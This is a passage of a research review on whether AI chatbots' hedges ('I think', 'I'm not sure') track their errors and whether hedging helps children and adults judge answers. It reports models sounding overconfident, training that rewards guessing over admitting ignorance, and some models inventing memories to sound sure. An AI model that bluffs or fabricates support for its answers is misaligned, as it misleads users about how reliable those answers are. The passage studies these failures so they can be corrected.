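| Middle school, aged 10 to 13 | 24 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school, aged 14 to 18 | 15 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Both younger groups set the chatbot's confidence higher and its transparency lower than the high school pupils did. No elementary pupil chose the lowest confidence setting, which made the chatbot hedge. High school pupils tended to say that a trustworthy chatbot admits its limits.

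Of the 34 chatbots that some middle school pupils built for hobbies and entertainment, five were designed to give incorrect answers and another five gave nonsense or went off topic. The instructions for one included "Never admit you're wrong". A pupil who had made a "false GPT" and a "science GPT" called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

This use of "trustworthy" is odd but coherent. People say they trust a smoke alarm to go off, and these pupils trusted the bot to be wrong. But a child who calls a chatbot trustworthy may not be saying anything about whether its answers are true. Some elementary pupils used a different standard. Their teacher reported that they discussed a chatbot based on a character from a class story and decided they couldn't trust him because he had eaten a whole picnic.

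The pupils' praise looks generous even if the bots are judged by whether they did what they were built to do. The researchers had an AI model rate how closely the bots' replies matched their designs, on a scale from 1 to 4. The middle school hobby bots, which included the deliberately wrong ones, scored lowest, at 2.56.

One pupil turned confidence "way up" on a bot meant to give wrong answers but chose the middle setting for a school bot, so that users could correct it. This pupil clearly knew that a chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. A high school pupil found that a bot set to high confidence and assertiveness rejected corrections, but changed its answer when both sliders were in the middle. These pupils cared about a bot's confidence mainly because it affected whether the bot would accept corrections, which is different from using confidence to decide which answers to check.

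Age may not explain the differences between the three groups, which Ozturk and colleagues acknowledge also differed in many other ways. The elementary pupils attended a three-week summer programme at rural schools, the middle school pupils a two-day camp at a university, and the high school pupils weekly online sessions. The lessons, activities and data collection methods also differed. The youngest children used a special version of the software to turn a toy into a talking character, and a bold toy differs from a homework helper that never hedges. The researchers didn't interview these children or ask them directly what makes a chatbot trustworthy. They describe the age differences as hypotheses for future controlled research.

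The comparison also calls for caution because it counts chatbots rather than children. In middle school, 24 pupils built 58 chatbots, so a few keen pupils could have had a large effect on the average. Another reason is that the platform secretly replaced some replies with plausible false ones when it judged a pupil's instructions to be vague, so some pupils saw many more errors than others. The joke bots don't explain the gap in confidence between middle and high school, though, because the gap was larger for schoolwork bots than for all bots together. Schoolwork bots averaged 2.69 in middle school and 2.13 in high school.

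If the age difference is real, a chatbot that hedges will sound less like the chatbots younger children would build. But those children might still be more careful with a hesitant answer.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

Children in the naming experiments showed their trust by accepting or rejecting a name, which comes close to reliance. Much research on children and AI uses questionnaires instead. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) developed one, the K-AI Trust scale, for children aged 9 to 11.

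They began by giving 289 pupils at an Italian primary school a simplified version of an adult scale. The children had trouble understanding its statements, such as "My tendency to trust computers is high". In answer to background questions, 50 pupils said that what a voice assistant says is always true, and about half the pupils said that it is sometimes true.

The researchers then had 85 of the pupils ask ChatGPT a few maths questions aloud and fill in a first draft of the new scale. A similar group of 85 completed the final version, which has nine questions with five possible answers each. Its topics include whether smart systems are safe, useful and capable of mistakes, and whether the child would rely on a computer for help. The average score was 3.03 out of 5.

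The scale is at an early stage. The researchers assume that the answers reflect a single underlying attitude, but that model fitted the data poorly. Answers about whether systems should ask permission to use personal data were almost unrelated to the other answers. Another question asks whether the child would trust intelligent systems more after learning how they work. A child could say yes because they already trust the systems or because they currently trust them little.

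Ragone and colleagues conclude from the moderate averages that the children neither overtrusted nor distrusted AI, but an average score can't show that because it doesn't compare trust with accuracy. A child who believed ChatGPT's right answers and doubted its wrong ones could score 3, and so could a child who did the reverse. ChatGPT got some of the maths questions wrong, which surprised, amused or confused the children, but the scale has no question about whether a child believed a wrong answer.

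Children's stated opinions of a machine can also differ from how they would use its answers. *Does your robot know?* (2021), a proposal for robots that help children search for information, describes a child who said they did not trust a robot. When asked whether they would comply with it, the child answered, "if the robot says so, it must be true". A questionnaire about the robot would have recorded distrust, although the child was apparently ready to accept whatever it said.

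### Machines that hedge to children

None of these experiments varied how sure a machine sounded and measured whether children believed it. Such studies seem to be very rare, so most claims about how children respond to a chatbot's hedges are extrapolated from research on human speakers.

The word game came close to testing a blanket hedge, though it wasn't designed to. Both partners introduced every suggestion with "I think it is a...", whether right or wrong, and most children followed the suggestions in the early rounds. But no group heard the suggestions without the hedge, so we can't tell whether it reduced trust a little or not at all.

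*Does your robot know?* proposes that a robot should express uncertainty when it detects that a child trusts it too much. But the robot's hedges would then depend on the child's attitude, not on how likely the answer was to be wrong. A trusting child would hear hedges on good answers and might learn that they mean nothing. *Designing Conversational Robots with Children during the Pandemic* (2022) describes a related project in which 30 children aged 10 to 12 played a quiz over video call with a trustworthy robot and an untrustworthy one. The researchers measured the children's attitudes with questionnaires and interviews, but the paper doesn't describe a comparison of hedged and unhedged answers.

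The most relevant result comes from a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which Ozturk and her colleagues cite. Learners who used an imperfect teaching chatbot adopted its incorrect answers less often when it expressed uncertainty. But the learners may not have been children, and accepting fewer wrong answers is an improvement only if they kept accepting the right ones.

Researchers could adapt the methods they already use with people. Kushnir and colleagues report that four-year-olds' word learning and brain activity differ depending on whether the teacher sounds confident or uncertain. A voice assistant could teach the same words in the same two tones. For older children, a chatbot could answer a set of questions, hedging mostly on the ones it gets wrong, while researchers record which answers the children check. If the children later learned which answers were wrong, researchers could also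 test whether the commitment account applies to machines. If it does, children should lose more trust in the chatbot after a confident mistake than after a hedged one.

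## Do AI systems hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

A chatbot that hedged mostly on its wrong answers would help listeners of any age decide what to check. Most language models don't hedge this way unless instructed or trained to, although they produce other signals that separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. If "Canberra" gets 95% after "The capital of Australia is", software can treat that as high confidence. But the probability depends on the wording as well as the fact. A model that might begin with either "Canberra" or "It's Canberra" splits its probability between them, even though they mean the same thing.

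Liu and Cohan estimated confidence from another signal, how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question several times. A model that names the same city in all ten tries is probably surer than one that names six different cities. But repeating the question takes several times as much computing, and a model can make the same mistake every time.

Finally, a model can describe its own confidence, either as a number ("80% sure") or with a hedge. This takes little computation, and it is often the only signal available to outsiders. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies often hide the word probabilities of their commercial models.

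To turn word probabilities or agreement into a hedge, developers have to match scores to phrases, for example by using "I'm not sure, but" for any score below 50%. Software can add the phrase afterwards, or developers can train the model on examples that pair scores with phrases. A hedge that the model writes unprompted needs no conversion, but it may not reflect either word probabilities or agreement.

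### How well hedges match accuracy

Tao and colleagues compared these signals on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences and used it to convert each model's wording into a confidence score. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

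| Model | Hedges without instructions | Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | Stated number | Agreement among repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | no figure |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | no figure |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

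Without instructions, the hedges of four of these six models did not help predict their errors. Telling the models to hedge when unsure improved the hedging of all six, but few users would think to do that. GPT-5-mini did better without instructions, but its refusals may explain much of its score because the researchers counted "I don't know" as zero confidence. On two easier sets of questions, its hedges scored only 0.54 and 0.57. GPT-5 hedged more accurately when it reasoned at length before answering.

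A newer test also found that hedges are a weak sign of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five downloadable models on 142 factual questions, each asked in a complete version and in one that left out a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" For about a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

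Across both versions, the models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. A reader who checked every hedged answer would check about 17% of all answers and catch 25% of the errors. Checking the same number at random would catch about 17% of the errors, so checking hedged answers is slightly more efficient but still misses most errors. The models may do better in ordinary use, because the researchers asked for concise answers and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. The researchers also did not count "likely" as a hedge, so the models may have marked slightly more than 25% of their errors.

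A reader who has learned how confident a particular model usually is when it uses a phrase could still misjudge its confidence in a new sentence. Liu and Cohan measured this error by using the model's average confidence for each phrase on one task to predict its confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points within the same task and 26 points on a different task. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were only 8 and 12 points, but its confidence hardly differed between phrases, so its choice of phrase conveyed little.

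None of these studies tested models released in the second half of 2026, which may hedge better.

### What a model means by "very likely"

Researchers can give a model a probability and ask it to choose a word to express it, or they can collect its hedged answers and check how many are right. The two methods can give very different impressions.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) used the first method in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, presented as predictions about events such as floods, cancer or a good night for the northern lights, and had them choose one of seven phrases for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger words for higher probabilities. Its choices were also close to expert definitions, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models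 were much smaller, and their errors averaged between 24 and 41 points.

The models also had to say how certain each prediction was, which depended on how tightly the 100 numbers clustered. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this task, or 0.57 when the researchers measured the spread differently. All nine models relied on a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The test may be too harsh, because it penalises models for leaving phrases unused, and a sensible person might not call any of these predictions "completely uncertain". Even in the most scattered lists, the numbers typically lay within about 7 percentage points of the middle.

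*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the second method to an older model, GPT-4o. The researchers had the model answer science questions with hedges and boosters, then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answers were right. For "very likely", that number was 36%, while people take the phrase to mean about 85%. For "almost certain" it was 68%, against 92% for people, and for "I think" it was 71%, against 63%. A reader would therefore trust this model's "almost certain" far more than its "I think", although the two were about equally reliable.

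The individual figures are not very reliable, since they all come from one set of questions. "Likely" came out at 0%, probably because the model used it too rarely for a sound estimate. Still, the two studies measure different skills. GPT-5.4 can choose a suitable word for an 85% probability, but that does not show that it can tell when its own answer has an 85% chance of being right.

### Why models sound too sure

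Some of the overconfidence seems to arise late in training. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces measurements showing that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning than before, when the match was close.

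The scores used in training often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with boosters such as "definitely", and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training on such scores would teach a model to drop "I think" without adding "definitely". Overconfident chatbots do usually state their mistakes plainly. Sadi and colleagues found boosters in only 2% of wrong answers.

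Tests of accuracy also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and *p* is the chance of being right, then:

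*average score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L*

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy was slightly higher, but it made almost three times as many mistakes.

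Ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, can also make a useful safeguard look bad. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The researchers also tried stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. When the penalty was 3 points or more, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

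These tests better explain why models say "I don't know" too little than why they hedge too little. A grader who compares answers with a key will usually accept "I think it's Canberra", so hedging doesn't lower the model's score. But hedging a wrong answer doesn't raise the score either, so the tests give developers no incentive to make models hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. The raters' preference for confident answers explains the missing hedges more directly.

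### Hedges that have little to do with error

Models also hedge for reasons unrelated to the chance of a mistake. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while having them play different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. In a conversation between a citizen and a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often with both a word and a number. In a neutral conversation, most used only one of these or neither. Because the questions were the same, much of the extra hedging was probably deference copied from human writing.

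The role also changed how well the wording matched accuracy. Some models in some roles hedged only wrong answers and used boosters only on right ones, while others tended to do the reverse. The match also varied by school subject. The models were all from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

A model's choice of phrase also partly reflects how common the phrase is in ordinary text. Ulmer and colleagues found moderate correlations (0.33 to 0.53) between how often hedges and boosters appeared in various collections of writing and how often they appeared in the models' answers. They also cite a study in which a user's uncertainty affected the model's.

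Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient might therefore get a vaguer answer than a calm patient with the same risk.

A company might also train a model to hedge medical or legal answers to limit its liability, though this is a guess about motives. Such hedges would mean that the subject is sensitive, not that the answer is doubtful. Safety warnings can cause the same confusion. A reader might mistake a warning about the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia for doubt about the answer.

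### Training a model to hedge better

Other signals from a model are often more informative than its usual hedges about whether its answer is right. In the table above, agreement among repeated answers scored between 0.73 and 0.78 for four models, while the unprompted hedges of three of them scored about 0.5. Developers can try to train models to express this information in their wording.

Two projects from 2022 introduced the main approaches. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage that better matched its accuracy. Mielke and colleagues used a separate program to estimate how likely a chatbot's answer was to be correct, then used that estimate to control how sure the chatbot sounded.

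Tao and colleagues applied a similar idea to Qwen3-8B, a small model. They had it answer each of 200 questions ten times, measured how much its answers agreed, and sorted the results into five levels of confidence. They then trained it on sentences that expressed the matching level of confidence. On NQ-Open, a set of easier questions, the score for how well its hedges separated right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.50 to 0.73. The average gap between how sure it sounded and how often it was right fell from 44 to 28 percentage points.

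On SimpleQA, the score rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, below the 0.66 that the untrained model reached when told to hedge. The gap narrowed only from 78 to 76 points, so the model's answers to hard questions still sounded far too sure.

Another option is to correct how people interpret the model's words, without changing the model. Duan and colleagues used their fitted numbers for each phrase to predict which of GPT-4o's answers to school maths problems were right. The predictions scored 0.41, worse than guessing, when based on the meanings people give the phrases, and about 0.6 when based on the fitted meanings. Software could use a table of fitted meanings to replace a misleading phrase before the reader sees it, but the table would need updating for each model and perhaps each subject.

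These methods treat a hedge as good if it matches the model's confidence or accuracy. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) instead trained models on how a listener would react. One model, the speaker, gave ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each answer. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text so that the listener would judge mainly how sure the speaker sounded.

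They then trained the speaker to prefer outcomes in which the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. Having a right answer rejected ranked lower, and having a wrong answer accepted ranked lowest. This training covers more than hedges, because a speaker can also sound sure by adding details. Before training, some models invented memories to support their answers, such as having seen a film in the cinema.

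After training, the speaker models hedged more when unsure, sounded more authoritative when right, and more often declined to answer questions they would probably have got wrong. In a test with human listeners and 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers than before training, and their acceptance of right answers did not drop significantly. Calibrated trust requires this pattern, although a test of this size could miss a small loss of trust in right answers.

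Later work has extended these methods. In a study from the same year, described by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, Band and colleagues applied a similar idea to long answers and judged a model's confidence statements by whether they helped readers make well-calibrated predictions. Leng and colleagues (2025) retrained the reward model, which had favoured confident-sounding answers. Eikema and colleagues (2025) trained models to match their hedges to their own uncertainty, which improved the match.

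The listener in LACIE was a language model, which may react to hedges quite differently from a seven-year-old or someone reading in a second language. Developers could train a speaker for these people, but they would first need data on how such people respond to a chatbot's wording.

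## Do AI hedges improve the judgement of non-experts?

Better hedging is worth the effort only if it helps people make better decisions. Researchers who test this usually add their own hedges to the answers instead of using the model's, which lets them change the wording while keeping everything else the same.

### "I'm not sure, but..." on medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran one of the first large tests. They gave 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and let them look things up however they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were right.

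One group saw only plain answers. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. The agreement rates in the table follow from the accuracy the researchers reported.

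| Group | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but..." | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but..." | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points | 67.9% |
| No AI answers (reached the same answer alone) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points | 74.2% |

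The first-person hedge lowered overall agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and made people's final answers more accurate. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that could be due to chance. In both groups, people agreed less with wrong answers and about as much as before with right ones, as calibrated trust requires. This last comparison was exploratory because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

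Although the hedges were placed at random, they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably by reminding them to check. People in the first-person group said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. People who check an answer usually keep it if it is right and may drop it if it is wrong. Some of the agreement with right answers therefore came from people who had looked them up, so reliance, meaning accepting an answer unchecked, probably fell for right answers too.

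The group without AI got the most answers right and took less time, about 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for the group with plain answers. The hedges therefore removed only part of the harm done by the wrong answers. The result is weak evidence about AI search in general, because this system was wrong half the time.

### A doubtful system or a difficult question?

The two hedges seem to have worked differently. People in the impersonal group agreed with 85% of unhedged answers and 71% of hedged ones. The gap in the first-person group was only about 6 points, which could be due to chance. But people in that group were also warier of unhedged answers. They agreed with 56% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% both in the impersonal group and among people who never saw a hedge.

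"I'm not sure" may therefore have made people doubt the system, while "it's not clear" made them doubt the particular answer. Participants' explanations fit this reading. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. If a system hedges on the answers people should doubt, its designers would want people to doubt those answers rather than the system, so the impersonal wording may be better than its weaker overall results suggest.

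The hedges were random, but nothing in the task could have shown participants this. Most of those who saw them (102 of 186) thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that it was trying to seem thoughtful or avoid liability.

### When people have nothing else to go on

Participants in the medical experiment could search the web when a hedge made them suspicious. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied people who had only their own knowledge and the model's answer. They showed 301 American adults, all native English speakers, 40 questions each with a language model's answers. Some groups got trivia, and others got multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history. Participants estimated the chance that each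 answer was right.

The 122 people who read the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that didn't reach readers.

The other 179 people read explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These openings strongly affected people's estimates, which rose with each step in stated confidence. The shortest explanations contained only the opening and the answer, about nine words in all, while the longest typically ran to between 64 and 115 words. People trusted the longer ones more, although the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. If a chatbot writes "I'm not sure" and then explains at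 length, the added length may therefore weaken the hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed these results using only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. For example, they kept "I am not sure" only when the model's confidence was low. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the usual explanations. This held for all three models in the study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o).

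This is good evidence that hedges can do more than lower trust uniformly. But every participant saw a mixture of fitting and unfitting wording, and they might have paid more attention to hedges that always fitted.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even when the model's hedges were appropriate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but had no better answers of their own. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

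People's answers improved in the medical experiment, where the hedges were uninformative but they had a search engine, and stayed the same in this one, where the selected hedges were informative but they had no way to check. A hedge on a homework question may help a teenager who has a textbook and knows how to use it, and do nothing for one who doesn't.

### Is a moderate tone best?

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) tested how strongly an AI assistant should hedge. Their 156 participants played Codenames, a game in which players guess words from a clue, with a simulated assistant. The assistant expressed high, medium or low uncertainty to different groups. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust, the greatest satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the assistant was accurate.

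If medium hedging raises trust in an inaccurate assistant as well as an accurate one, it doesn't help people tell the two apart, which is a reason not to make a chatbot always sound moderately unsure. The better performance is a benefit, but it may not extend beyond a guessing game, where a tentative suggestion is a natural starting point for a player's own ideas. Xu and colleagues advise developers to work on accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

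### The same readers in two languages

How much people discount a hedge depends partly on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first instructed GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages (English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin) and to say how sure they were.

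The models' confidence phrases reflected the norms of each language. In Japanese, where writers hedge often, 59% of GPT-4o's confidence phrases were weak ones like "I think". In English, only about 4% were weak and 42% were boosters, while in Mandarin 80% were boosters. The phrases were a poor guide to accuracy in every language. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used boosters, and the Llama models were about equally accurate regardless of the phrase used.

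The researchers then tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom reported advanced skills in that language and English. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each person saw hard geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", 30 in English and 30 in their other language. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI response to each question, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the response or look the answer up.

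People relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English when it used any confidence phrase, including a hedge. The same people answered in both languages, so differences between Japanese and English speakers can't explain the result. Hedges in French and German had much the same effect as in English.

The most likely explanation is that a phrase has less effect as it becomes more common. If a speaker says "I think" in most sentences, the phrase gives little reason to doubt any particular one, and a listener who knows this is right to pay it less attention. Discounting these particular hedges would also have done people little harm, since the hedges were barely related to errors. But a developer who tests a hedge on English speakers and then translates it could be wrong to expect the same caution from Japanese readers.

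Rathi and colleagues also estimate how often people would rely on a wrong answer that contains a booster. For GPT-4o in English, 11.3% of the answers with boosters were wrong, and people relied on boosters 66.3% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 7.5%. In Japanese, the figures are 14.9% and 78.9%, for a risk of 11.7%. These are predictions, because nobody in the experiment saw a complete answer.

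The comparison also leaves out how often boosters appear. In English, 42 boosters per 100 answers would lead people to rely on a wrong answer in about 3 cases. Japanese has at most 41 per 100, which would lead to no more than about 5 such cases. If it has fewer than about 27, there would be fewer cases than in English. But hedged answers can be wrong too, and people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese, so the overall risk could still be higher there.

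The experiment measured general willingness to rely on an answer and couldn't show whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. We can also learn little from it about people with weaker language skills, because these bilinguals noticed the hedges and adjusted to local habits, whereas the Serbian students often didn't notice English hedges.

### Learners who don't notice the mistakes

People learning a new subject have a harder task than quiz players, because they need to understand the answer as well as decide whether to accept it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) programmed errors into a chatbot's answers to test how well learners cope with them. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants were college students and adult learners studying introductory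 statistics. They had an online textbook, search engines and a button for reporting problems, and received a small bonus for using the button.

Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error the chatbot made. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already believed, which is little use to a beginner. People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. Scores dropped more among women and among participants who knew less about statistics.

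Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, gave some learners a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. These learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

A blanket hedge doesn't show which answers to doubt, so these learners may have accepted fewer answers overall. That would fit the researchers' recommendations to make the hedges more credible and to keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

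They also tried shorter answers, which helped learners detect logical errors but didn't lead them to use other resources more. This fits the finding that longer explanations increase trust without improving judgement. A step that doesn't follow may be easier to see with less text around it.

The learners in the 2026 study were probably adults too, since *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025) describes this line of work as research on adult learners. The result is therefore weak evidence about a ten-year-old.

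### Blanket hedges and selective ones

None of these experiments compared a hedge on every answer with a hedge mainly on wrong answers. The medical experiment allows a rough estimate of the difference, because it included both right and wrong answers, each with and without a hedge. The table is based on the results for "It's not clear, but..." and on the assumption that people would react to each hedge as they did in the experiment.

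| Answers that carry the hedge | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 67% | 28 points | 64% |
| All | 83% | 52% | 31 points | 66% |
| Only the wrong ones | 95% | 52% | 43 points | 71% |
| Only the right ones | 83% | 67% | 16 points | 58% |

By this estimate, a perfectly selective hedge raises accuracy by about 7 points and a blanket hedge by about 2. For "I'm not sure, but...", estimated accuracy is about 68% with no hedges, 71% with a blanket hedge and 72% with a selective one. Being selective matters less for this hedge because it also made people warier of unhedged answers.

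No model hedges perfectly, though. Sadi and colleagues found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. At those rates, the accuracy in the table would be about 65%, slightly below the accuracy with a blanket hedge. Selective hedges are much better than blanket ones only if the model is good at detecting its own errors.

Assuming that people react the same way each time probably makes the blanket hedge look better than it is. After seeing "it's not clear" on a hundred answers in a row, most people would surely stop reading it, much as people gave less weight to hedges in Japanese. They might learn to take a selective hedge more seriously if it were reliable.

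*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, in which 210 people judged an AI partner's moves in a puzzle task. One group read the partner's usual messages, and two others each read a different kind of hedged message. Both kinds of hedge made the partner seem much less sure, with ratings of 59 and 57 out of 100, compared with 86 for the usual messages. Only the first kind clearly helped people treat correct and wrong moves differently.

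The second kind of hedge appeared whenever a measure of the AI's own uncertainty passed a threshold. People who read these messages accepted 60% of the correct moves, compared with 79% for the usual messages and 74% for the first kind of hedge. The researchers describe this condition as exploratory, and it had only 42 participants. Still, the two hedges had nearly the same effect on how sure the AI seemed but different effects on people's judgement, so measuring only perceived confidence would have made them look equally good.

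Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Radensky and colleagues (2023) in which a music recommendation system showed its confidence through words and colours. Signals that matched the system's accuracy increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance, although people may still have rejected some good recommendations.

Information about uncertainty can also have no visible effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Those who read explanations of its uncertainty were as confident in their decisions as those who didn't, at 5.78 out of 7. They were almost as confident after wrong advice (5.76) as after right advice (5.80), and the explanations didn't change how much people said they relied on the system.

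General warnings have the same weakness as blanket hedges. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using AI for health information lowered trust but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on it.

### Children, weak readers and regular users

The participants in these experiments were mostly adults who read well. Some of the children who designed chatbots with Ozturk and colleagues thought they would trust a chatbot more if its confidence matched its accuracy. That is encouraging, but a child who approves of honest hedging can still accept a hedged answer without questioning it. The experiments with human speakers suggest this, because young children often follow a lone speaker who admits to guessing.

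The medical experiment selected for careful readers. Kim and colleagues recruited experienced online workers with approval ratings of at least 99%, then excluded 252 of the 656 people who finished, using tests that included checks on speed and attention. Such checks are a sensible way to remove bots and people who click at random. But people who read slowly, skim or struggle with instructions are also more likely to fail them, and they are the people most likely to miss a hedge.

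The closest evidence on low literacy is about knowledge of chatbots, not reading skill. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how accurately people answered questions after seeing a chatbot's answer. When the chatbot was wrong, people who understood chatbots better answered more accurately, and people who trusted chatbots more answered less accurately. Trust helped when the chatbot was right. People who thought they were familiar with a topic also did worse when the chatbot was wrong, so telling users to rely on what they know could backfire.

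The experiments were also short. Participants in the medical one spent about 20 minutes with a system they would never use again, while people who use a chatbot every day may learn how reliable its hedges are or stop noticing them. In ordinary use, people rarely check answers systematically, according to research cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), so a hedge that works by prompting a web search may help less than it does in an experiment.

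Practice alone seems unlikely to teach people which answers to doubt. When Jones and colleagues didn't reveal the correct answers, undergraduates followed the assistant about as often in later conversations as in earlier ones, even when it was wrong every time. By the last question, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for a true answer than for a false one. The study covered only five conversations in one sitting, but people who use an assistant for longer often don't find out the correct answers either.

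## Do numbers, pictures or standing warnings work better than hedges?

Instead of writing "probably", a chatbot could print "70%", colour seven dots out of ten, or show a fixed notice that it can make mistakes. Unlike a word, a number specifies what chance the speaker has in mind. But the reader still has to notice the signal, understand what it refers to and decide what to do about it.

### Putting the number beside the word

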